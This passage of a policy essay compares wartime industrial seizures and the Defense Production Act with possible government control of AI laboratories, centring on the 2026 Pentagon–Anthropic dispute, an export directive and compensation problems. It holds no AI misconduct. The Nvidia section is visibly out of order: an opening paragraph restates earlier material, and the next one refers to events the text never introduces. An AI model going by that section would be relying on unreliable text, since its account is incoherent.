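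Higgs also points to Truman's support for unions and his dislike of the Taft–Hartley Act. But Truman had already used the act's emergency procedure nine times, so dislike alone cannot explain his choice. He used it again later in 1952, during a strike at an American Locomotive plant in Dunkirk, New York.

Lawyers, Guns & Money emphasizes the November election, in which the Democrats needed a large labor vote. An injunction against more than half a million steelworkers would have been a far greater political risk than one against the workers at a single plant. But the steelworkers had delayed their strike for 100 days and accepted the board's proposals, so Truman could reasonably have considered an injunction unfair to them. Both considerations favored seizure, and it is hard to tell which mattered more to him.

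## Emergency powers after 1952 and their use on AI companies

Truman's lawyers had called the Defense Production Act's procedures too cumbersome for the steel dispute, but the act became the main American law for directing industry in an emergency. Its power to take property lapsed in June 1953, a few weeks before the Korean War ended. In 2026 officials threatened to use the act's remaining powers against the AI laboratory Anthropic. According to a newspaper report that the Pentagon denies, they also discussed using them to pressure the chipmaker Nvidia.

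### What Congress kept and what it let lapse

The act of September 1950 had seven parts, called titles, and borrowed heavily from Second World War laws. The table is based on testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025).

| Title | What it let the president do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put defense orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities | In force |
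| II | Requisition materials, property and facilities | Lapsed June 30, 1953 |
| III | Finance the expansion of production | In force |
| IV | Set ceilings on prices and wages | Lapsed April 30, 1953 |
| V | Settle labor disputes | Lapsed April 30, 1953 |
| VI | Control consumer and real estate credit | Lapsed June 30, 1953 |
| VII | Use general powers, such as collecting information from companies | In force |

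The Defense Production Act of 1950 therefore no longer lets a president take over a factory. Title I instead lets the president issue compulsory orders, which leave the owners in charge. The Selective Service Act of 1948 had its own seizure clause.

The surviving titles need regular renewal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), all but a few of the act's provisions have always had an expiry date, which Congress moved in December 2025 from January 30 to September 30, 2026. A stopgap budget law then extended the act again. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a section extending the act, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the law, which funds the government until December 11, in early September. Phillips's *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump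 could use in an AI emergency* (2026) confirmed on September 18 that the act was due to expire in December.

As of late November, there was no sign that Congress had renewed the Defense Production Act again. The December 2025 extension had passed as part of the annual defense bill, but the next defense bill was stuck in the Senate, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a proposed rewrite of the act, which was another possible route to renewal.

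### Do emergencies leave government permanently larger?

Robert Higgs, who counted the labor seizures of 1945 and 1946, is best known for arguing in *Crisis and Leviathan* that government grows in an emergency and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. He argues that each crisis therefore leaves government larger than it would otherwise have been.

The American seizures are poor evidence for this if the test is who ended up controlling the businesses, because the railroads, the telephone lines, Montgomery Ward and the steel mills all went back to their owners. Britain kept more of the companies it took over, including Short Brothers, which it bought during the war and mostly owned until 1989.

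The thesis holds up much better for legal powers. Congress passed the transportation law of 1916 with one war in view, and Truman used it 34 years later during another. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, has lasted even longer. Congress has since extended it to natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Presidents have used it to keep gas and electricity flowing to California utilities, to get food and bottled water to Puerto Rico after a hurricane, and to relieve a shortage of baby formula.

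President Donald Trump has recently used the Defense Production Act for similarly varied purposes. In June 2026, during the war with Iran, he invoked it so that arms makers could work together on bottlenecks in munitions production. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes voluntary agreements between the government and private firms. The railroads had tried to cooperate in 1917 without this kind of legal basis. In October he invoked the act to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production. Analysts doubted that this would lower prices because refineries were already running at full capacity.

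Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that a law for wartime mobilization has become a general tool of presidential intervention in the economy. This fairly describes the act's scope but leaves out the powers Congress gave up. Four of the seven titles ended within three years of the act's passage, including those covering requisition and price control, the most intrusive powers.

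The Korean emergency also only partly explains the growth since then. Later Congresses chose to extend the law to hurricanes and terrorism, and majorities have repeatedly voted to renew it. Widening an existing act was probably easier than passing a new one, as Higgs would expect. His thesis therefore holds for the government's authority to give orders and spend money, but not for its possession of private firms.

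### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes Anthropic's account, from a court filing, of how its dispute with the Defense Department began. The department started using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. That September, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

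In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to accept.

AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists three threats: Anthropic could lose its contract, the Pentagon could label it a "supply chain risk", or the government could invoke the Defense Production Act to use Claude more broadly without the company's consent. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the dispute was more about who would decide how Claude could be used than about any planned use.

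The threats were hard to reconcile. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that an order under the act would imply that Claude was essential to the military, while the label would imply that Anthropic was a danger to it. An official could believe both if he thought the model was valuable and the company's control over it was the danger. But the remedies still conflicted, since one would have forced Anthropic to supply the military and the other would have stopped it from doing so.

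### What the act could make an AI company do

Under Title I, the president can require a company to put a defense order ahead of its other work and to accept an order he considers it capable of filling. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he thinks necessary for national defense. The table applies these powers, and the power to collect information, to four possible demands, largely following Rozenshtein's analysis.

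| Demand | Likely authority | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| Report on training and safety tests | Title VII, information | President Joe Biden used it for this in 2023 |
| Serve the military first, with the product other customers get | Title I, priority | Well established |
| Supply Claude without the contract's limits on use | Title I, priority or allocation | Disputed; the broad wording on allocation helps the government |
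| Retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions | Title I, compelled acceptance | Weaker, because this looks like a new product |

Biden's order, which Trump later repealed, makes it harder to argue that the Defense Production Act does not cover AI at all. But requiring a company to report test results leaves it free to decide what it sells, whereas an order under Title I could take that decision away.

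The disputed cases depend on whether the government is asking for something the company already makes. The government could argue that removing the contract's limits on Claude would change only the terms of sale, because the model would have the same weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model and can be copied as a file). Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

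Federal regulations give the company some support. A supplier may reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The same administration controls the Commerce Department, so it could direct otherwise. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Rozenshtein quotes, thought neither side had "a slam dunk".

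Some federal agencies believe the Defense Production Act lets them make companies accept orders for products they do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces who has studied the act's reach, thinks Congress would have had to state this clearly. He also notes that the government has barely used the act's allocation power since the Korean War. Courts therefore have few precedents to follow. They have also recently been skeptical when officials claim sweeping powers from vague laws. The Supreme Court, for example, struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

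A demand to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. The Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology, which gives the government an argument. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases a magistrate judge refused, saying the government wanted authority that Congress had chosen not to grant. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders, while the act expressly allows compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic. But Anthropic could argue that training a model involves editorial choices and that forced retraining would violate its freedom of speech, a question no court has settled.

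Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that nobody had ever used the 1950 act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service. That is true of this act, but the government has imposed terms on unwilling companies before. In 1942, the Army brought in another firm to run the S. A. Woods plant on the labor terms the company's president had refused, which was possible because a shell factory could run under new managers. The 1950 act in its present form does not let the government install a new operator when a company refuses, and provides only for criminal penalties and a court case.

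According to Bullock, a company that received an order would probably obey it under protest and ask a judge to suspend it. But officials might never need to issue one, because, as Baker observes, the possibility of using a power is sometimes enough to get a result. Lincoln's government mostly held its railroad act in reserve for the northern lines, and the threat to condemn the Wright and Curtiss patents helped produce the aircraft pool of 1917. The threat of an order failed against Anthropic, and Amodei kept both restrictions.

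### The blacklisting and the lawsuits

Instead, the government carried out its threat to blacklist Anthropic. Trump and Hegseth announced in February that the company was a supply chain risk, and on March 4 Hegseth sent it formal notices under two laws. His department began removing Claude from its systems and barred its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Other federal agencies could still use them.

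Smith & Wesson defied the government in 1918 and S. A. Woods did so in 1942, and both lost control of their plants. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, along with sales to the Pentagon's contractors. The result may have been milder partly because the Pentagon had alternatives. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work.

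Anthropic challenged the notices in different courts, with conflicting results. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the department had violated the company's First Amendment rights by punishing it for its views. On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

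The dispute in Washington was partly about the word "manipulate". The statute covers the risk that someone might manipulate a product, and the majority took this to include arranging, operating or controlling it. Anthropic said that it builds restrictions into Claude, so the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would block uses the military considered authorized. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but they held that the law applied to its actions regardless of its motives.

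On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice and response the statute requires, a failure the majority had considered harmless.

The objection about scope is serious, because almost any software company controls what its product will do. The government's practical worry is also reasonable, since a military that depends on a model has to know when it will refuse. But the Pentagon could have addressed that worry by ending its own contract, whereas the designation also restricts what other companies may use in their work for the department.

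On November 18, the administration opposed Anthropic's request for rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. As of late November, the court did not appear to have decided, so the department's ban remained in force.

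### The order to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, while those lawsuits were under way, Anthropic shut off access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had ordered the company to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about "jailbreaks", methods of getting around a model's safety controls. It described the weaknesses as minor and also present in other companies' models.

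Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the directive most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic apparently covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

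The breadth also explains why a limit on foreigners closed the models to Americans. To keep the service open legally, Anthropic would have had to establish each user's nationality. A company can estimate a customer's location from an internet connection, but an engineer in California may be a foreign citizen. Shutting the models off for everyone was probably the only quick way to comply. Anthropic changed its safeguards, and the government lifted the restriction on June 30, 18 days after the shutdown.

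This was an order to stop. The government did not take possession of the company, its computers or its model weights, or appoint anyone to run them. The closest case from the earlier wars is the Navy's April 1917 order for amateurs to take down their radio antennas. An order to stop can cost an owner more than a seizure. The government paid the railroad companies a standard return while it held their lines, but an export restriction comes with no such payment.

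The directive also took much less time than defending a Defense Production Act order in court would have. It relied on a procedure Commerce already used, and Anthropic complied at once. The drawback was that the government did not publish its reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether the danger was real, why the government had singled out Anthropic, or whether the order was connected with the quarrel over military use. Just Security suggested that Commerce could answer these suspicions by issuing public guidance.

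By October the administration had a more general framework for AI models but had not released that either. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a de facto licensing system and notes that it is unclear which models it covers.

### The report about Nvidia

In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman lacked the authority to seize the nation's steel mills. Later presidents continued to use powers that Congress had granted by statute, including those in the Defense Production Act of 1950. In October 2023, President Biden invoked that act in Executive Order 14110 to require companies developing certain powerful AI models to report on their training activities and share safety test results with the government. The order did not seize any company or its models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

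*The Washington Post* then reported, citing three unnamed people, that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and other officials had discussed the Defense Production Act that weekend as a way to press the board. One of the three, an administration official, said the government could use the act to make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, which relays the *Post*'s account. That would have reduced the company's profits.

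A Defense Department official denied the story, telling *Newsweek* that the discussions "never happened" and that neither Hegseth, Feinberg nor Under Secretary Emil Michael had made such a proposal (Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* repeats the claim without the denial. Both accounts rest on unnamed officials, so the matter remains open. Even in the *Post*'s version, it was unclear whether anyone had raised the idea with Trump or Nvidia, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors had not felt threatened.

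The act would have been a poor tool for the purpose because it does not let the government choose a company's executives. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the *Post* that it did not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts either. He thought export controls would have worked better, according to Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*. Nvidia sells its chips around the world, so the government could easily have threatened its export licenses, and the company would have found the threat hard to ignore.

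Nobody disputes that the government pressed for Huang's return. Trump said he had spoken to the board and "convinced them", and Nvidia acknowledged input from senior levels of the government. In 1941, soldiers were already in the Air Associates factory when the War Department got the company's directors to replace its managers. Trump got the executive he wanted at Nvidia without any formal order that the company could have challenged in court.

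### Buying shares instead

The government can also gain influence over a company by buying part of it. In 2025 it became a large shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, and the Cato Institute, which opposes such deals, now keeps a public dashboard of federal ownership. Because the company agrees to the sale and is paid, the government does not have to prove an emergency or argue about just compensation. However, it gets less control than it would under emergency powers. A minority shareholder can vote and collect dividends, but cannot order a company to serve the military first or to withdraw a product.

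The main doubt is how free the company is to refuse. Power Jets formally agreed to its sale in 1944, but its directors had no real alternative. An American company that depends on export licenses or defense contracts may have more choice than Power Jets did, but less than it would have with a private investor.

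## Which lessons carry over to AI laboratories

When the Army took over the S. A. Woods factory in 1942, nearly everything it needed to make shells was on the site. Soldiers who occupied Anthropic's offices would control much less of its business. The company's models are files that it runs on computers rented from other firms. Its staff, who numbered about 5,300 in September 2026 according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, hold much of the knowledge needed to improve them.

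### A wartime plant and an AI laboratory

| | 1940s plant | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of control | To keep goods coming | To keep a service going, change a model, protect it or stop the training of a new one |
| Main assets | Buildings, machines and materials | Model weights, rented computing and staff knowledge |
| Time pressure | A late delivery was still useful | A model can fall behind its rivals within months |
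| Staff and customers | Mostly local workers; often one main customer, the armed forces | Many foreign staff; customers around the world |
| Sign that control could end | Work had resumed or output had recovered | No agreed sign |

The purpose of a seizure matters most, because a government can achieve some aims without taking possession of a company. The June 2026 order stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a seizure. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from the news site Axios, reports that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested letting the government block training or releases. He also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a laboratory could use a new model to develop the next one. The laboratory's own managers could carry out such orders.

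Protecting a model requires closer government involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop foreign states from stealing model weights. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing them. But a government could set security rules or send its own specialists without taking over the company.

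Officials would gain the most from taking possession of a laboratory if they wanted a different model and the managers refused to make it. But the people who knew how the laboratory worked would then give them the least help.

Rented computing complicates any takeover of an AI laboratory. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. It will also pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. President Wilson's 1917 railroad order covered tracks, terminals and telegraph lines. For similar control over a laboratory, a government would have to keep paying the laboratory's suppliers or give them orders too. Some of those suppliers also sell competing models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

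Delay would also do more damage than it did in wartime. Drawing on a few years of technical work at a leading laboratory, jhallard estimates in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a model the government obtained by compulsion would fall behind the best commercial ones within three months. Within a year, it might be worse than what skilled hobbyists could run. The US government held the railroads for 26 months, and a laboratory that stood still for that long might have little value left when it was returned. If the government wanted to stop dangerous work, the delay would be intentional, but competitors who kept going would still overtake the company.

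jhallard notes that AI laboratories employ a meaningful share of their staff on visas, so requiring security clearances could split research teams. Anthropic tells investors that visa decisions could affect its employees, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek news report. Its customers include more than 30 percent of the world's 2,000 largest companies, according to the news report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. These companies could move to another supplier if they distrusted a government operator, whereas an arms plant's main customer was often the government.

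### When the managers object

Wartime governments usually relied on existing managers and had trouble when those managers refused to help. At S. A. Woods, the Army brought in the Murray Company, which made cotton machinery. At Air Associates, the new managers fell behind on deliveries until the old team returned. Sewell Avery of Montgomery Ward kept running most of his company by telephone.

A government that removed a laboratory's managers would probably ask another laboratory to run it. The new operator could keep an existing model running, since it would already run similar ones. Training the next model would be much harder. jhallard thinks a competitor would immediately know how to use seized chips, but would struggle with techniques designed around a different kind of model. The most valuable knowledge is often unwritten, so officials could not seize it and pass it on. The new operator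 would also learn a direct competitor's secrets, which was less of a problem when a maker of cotton machinery took over a shell plant.

Anthropic's ownership structure creates another obstacle. The War Department got Air Associates' board to replace its managers, but a government could take every ordinary share in Anthropic and still not control its board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its first public sale of shares, describes a trust that elects a majority of the directors through a special class of shares. The trust's members have no financial interest in the company. Another special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

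The managers' cooperation would depend on what the government wanted. Avery opposed nearly everything the War Labor Board asked of him. Amodei refused to drop two limits on military and surveillance use, but he complied with the June order and now wants independent audits and a legal power to block training. Relying on existing managers might therefore work well if the government wanted to halt training, but badly if it wanted to force a company to produce a military model. Even a manager who favors a halt might resist one that applied only to his own company.

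### If the researchers leave

To keep workers in their jobs during the world wars, Britain used leaving certificates and the United States threatened strikers with the draft. These measures were better at keeping people at their machines than at making them think hard about a research problem.

Power Jets is a closer precedent. Sixteen senior engineers resigned after the British government stopped the company from making engines for flight. Britain kept its jet industry because Rolls-Royce and other firms already had engine programs. A government that damaged one AI laboratory might also have others to turn to, but it would have gained little from the seizure.

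jhallard imagines how a laboratory might decline after the government forced it to retrain a model. People would stop working late and would write more memos to protect themselves, so the job would take twice as long as usual. Three or four crucial researchers would leave over the course of a month, probably starting with those who work on making models safe. Their departures would force reorganizations that slowed other teams. As the company's value fell, employees who had stayed for their shares would leave too.

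Parts of this thought experiment rest on things that have happened. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety. According to jhallard, many important researchers are already rich, and those in California can move freely between competitors. Meta hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it had not rejoined the leading laboratories when the essay was written in early 2026. That suggests a government could not easily rebuild a team by hiring talented individuals.

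Public protest is weaker evidence that people would resign, because signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter urging their employers to refuse to let the government use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

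Automation may also weaken the researchers' position. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. jhallard thinks a laboratory that needed only 15 executives to oversee automated research would be much easier to control than one that depended on 200 irreplaceable researchers. On this view, a government could wait for research to be automated before taking control. But writing code is different from deciding which experiments to run, and Anthropic's workforce still grew by about 170 percent in a year.

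Some employees might welcome a halt. Ya Libnan reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. Others might move to a laboratory that could continue training, so a halt at one company could shift the work instead of stopping it.

### What the government could not give back

The railroad companies got their track back, though they argued for years about how much it had worn out under federal control. A government that returned an AI laboratory could keep a copy of its model weights, and the owners would have no sure way to check that officials had deleted it. Officials, or engineers from a competing company, would also still know the training methods they had learned.

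A copied model loses value quickly as better ones appear, but a training method might help a competitor for years. A laboratory's methods are valuable partly because they are secret, so the aircraft patent pool of 1917 is a poor guide to this problem. The pool changed who could use inventions and at what price, but the patents were already public. Power Jets is again a closer precedent, since the British government passed the company's know-how to other manufacturers and could not have taken it back.

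Officials could limit the damage by inspecting a model on the company's own systems, recording who had access and keeping competitors out. But these precautions would make it harder to bring in a new operator if the managers refused to cooperate. Extra copies of the weights would give foreign spies more places to steal them from. If Wiblin is right about existing thefts, owners have already lost some of the secrecy they would want compensation for.

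### What would end control

When the government seized a company over a labor dispute, it could leave once the dispute was settled. The Army left Air Associates three days after the company and the union signed a contract. If the government seized a laboratory over its terms of use, it could likewise leave once the company accepted new terms. But the dispute could recur with the next model, which might refuse different requests.

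Safety is a harder test to apply than the recovery of production under the Smith–Connally Act, because officials could count what a plant made. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests comparable checks for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. The project would set danger thresholds in advance and halt if it crossed one. Before each new stage, its developers would have to show that continuing was safe, and Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to refuse permission.

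A law could use similar checks to decide when to return a private laboratory. This would be better than relying on the president's judgment, as Roosevelt did when he returned Brewster Aeronautical in 1942. But Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that the science of evaluating AI models is still young. Officials who feared blame for an accident could delay the return by asking for more tests.

The end of a seizure might also depend on other countries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how a US national AI project would end among the problems that researchers still need to solve. Barnett and Scher prefer an international halt, which they think might last for decades. A seizure that lasted until the world agreed on safe AI could become ownership in practice. Another danger is that the event meant to end a seizure may never happen. The railroad law of 1918 tied its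 deadline to a peace treaty that went unratified.

A fixed expiry date would be safer, with independent evaluators deciding whether the laboratory could be returned earlier. The date should be in the original law, because a president who wanted to keep the laboratory could veto a later law ending government control. According to Wiblin, the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, but overriding a veto would take 290 and 67. Control might expire while the danger remained, but Congress would then have to vote openly to extend it.

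### Paying for a company that loses money

Suppose the government used the railroads' standard return to pay the owners of an AI laboratory whose last three yearly operating results were −$5 billion, −$8 billion and +$3 billion. The average would be:

(−5 − 8 + 3) ÷ 3 = −$3.3 billion

On a literal reading, the owners would owe the government $3.3 billion a year for taking their company. They would receive no compensation on a sensible reading, even if investors valued the company at hundreds of billions of dollars because they expected large future profits.

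The 1918 act made an exception for railroads whose recent improvements had not yet raised their income. A growing AI laboratory is in much the same position, but the act gave no separate formula for calculating compensation in such cases.

Anthropic's actual results raise the same problem. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third.

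Net income would be an even worse basis for payment. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that the company had net losses of $8.3 billion in 2024, $41.9 billion in 2025 and $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Much of the 2026 loss came from accounting charges on notes that investors could convert into shares. These charges grew as the company became more valuable, which could reduce the owners' payment under a formula based on net income.

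The next table compares other ways to pay for a year's use of the hypothetical laboratory. It assumes that investors have put in $60 billion and now value the company at $500 billion, and that a fair return is 6 percent a year.

| Basis | Yearly payment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year average income | Nothing | Ignores expected growth |
| Latest year's income | $3 billion | One year may be unusual |
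| Return on money invested | $3.6 billion | Rewards spending, whether or not it was wise |
| Return on market value | $30 billion | Makes taxpayers pay for hopes that may prove wrong |
| Losses the government caused | Whatever the owners can prove | Nobody can observe how the company would have done |

The last method resembles the Pewee Coal award and works best when an official's order has a clear cost, such as a wage increase. It would work badly for a laboratory that lost several months of research in a fast-moving market.

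The government could avoid estimating a yearly rent by buying the company outright. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) starts with a company that has 100 million shares trading at $2, all of which the government takes for $200 million. The owners might argue that a buyer would normally pay more than the market price to acquire a whole company. Britain's House of Lords rejected that argument in the Short Brothers case.

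Compensation would be harder to set for Anthropic because its special voting shares carry control but no right to profits. A court might value them at almost nothing because they produce no income, or very highly because nobody could run the company without them.

The price of the ordinary shares is also unstable. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion around the time it published its prospectus, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026), an opinion article, says the company priced its first public share sale on November 18. Investors may therefore now have a market price on which to base a claim, but the government could push that price down before buying. The prospectus warns that official actions could cost the company revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could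 hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A fair award would have to add back any fall caused by the threat of seizure, which would be difficult to separate from ordinary swings in AI shares.

Paying the owners would be only part of the cost. Anthropic has about $895 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reported in September, when the known figure was $518 billion, that the company could not cancel most of that amount. The SpaceXAI contracts alone would cost about $37 billion a year at the full monthly rate. The railroad companies paid their interest out of the standard return, but a laboratory that received nothing could not pay its suppliers.

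The government could cover a seized laboratory's bills, as it did for AT&T in 1918, but taxpayers would then carry the risk of losses. That risk would be greatest if the government stopped the laboratory from selling its models, because revenue would disappear while the computing bills continued.

### The positions today

Some writers on AI policy expect the government to add controls gradually, from reporting rules and inspectors to licenses and seats on company boards, and to take ownership only as a last resort. In jhallard's similar scenario, the government first demands access to a model, then tells the laboratory what to build, and finally gets board seats in return for a bailout. Events in 2026 fit the early steps. The Short Brothers case fits the later ones, because the British government tried milder remedies before it took the shares. The American telephone takeover of 1918 fits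 less well, since the government took the whole network at once, after the threatened telegraph strike had been called off.

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants to end private ownership of AI companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. After some readers took this as a bailout proposal, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He hopes to use the Defense Production Act, whose power to take property lapsed in 1953. The best precedent for taking a company without paying is the First World War seizure of German-owned businesses, but American AI companies are not enemy-owned. Employees would also lose their shares, which would give them another reason to leave.

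Other politicians want the public to share in the profits. The Associated Press's *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are All Talking* (2026) describes Senator Sanders's plan to place a 50 percent public stake in a wealth fund. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected that percentage but supported the general idea, and Trump spoke of a partnership with the American public. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the shares to fund Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. None of these plans would necessarily let officials decide how a company trained its models.

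Critics object even to partial government ownership. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes or general regulation. In *Government AI is a terrible idea*, former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg adds that a government with shares to protect would regulate less fairly. He also warns that the largest companies would find it easier to shut out smaller ones.

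The telephone takeover supports the critics. The Post Office raised rates while it was responsible for the network's losses, and it approved mergers that reduced competition. The railroads are harder for the critics to explain, because federal managers cleared the ports in 1918 after the companies' voluntary efforts had failed. The government-owned factories of the Second World War are even harder to explain, because they produced most of the country's synthetic rubber and magnesium.

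Those factories offer a better model for a public AI project than a seizure does, because the government paid for new capacity instead of taking over an unwilling company. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim makes a related argument based on the dam and factories that Wilson's government began at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, during the First World War. Congress refused to sell the factories to Henry Ford and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority. Kim describes calls for a similar public role in computing, electricity and data. Public computing would avoid many of the problems of compensating owners and returning their property, but the government would still need to attract researchers.

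In early 2026 Altman said he had long thought it might be better for the government to build AGI, although he considered nationalization unlikely on the current path. The chief executive of Palantir, a defense software company, predicted that the technology industry would provoke nationalization if it threatened white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Frank Whittle's experience should make Altman cautious, because Whittle asked the state to take over his whole industry and it nationalized only his company.

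Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, opposes both nationalization and government stakes. When an interviewer asked him on September 16 whether the government should own part of the major AI companies, he replied, "I hope not," according to BOL News. He prefers to enforce existing laws when products cause harm. The wartime record partly supports his view, since the government got most of its weapons from private firms under contract. But his department had threatened Anthropic with a compulsory order seven months earlier, and in 1942 the Navy took over Brewster because its contracts had not produced enough aircraft. Officials who oppose government ownership in general may still want control when a supplier they depend on refuses or fails to deliver.
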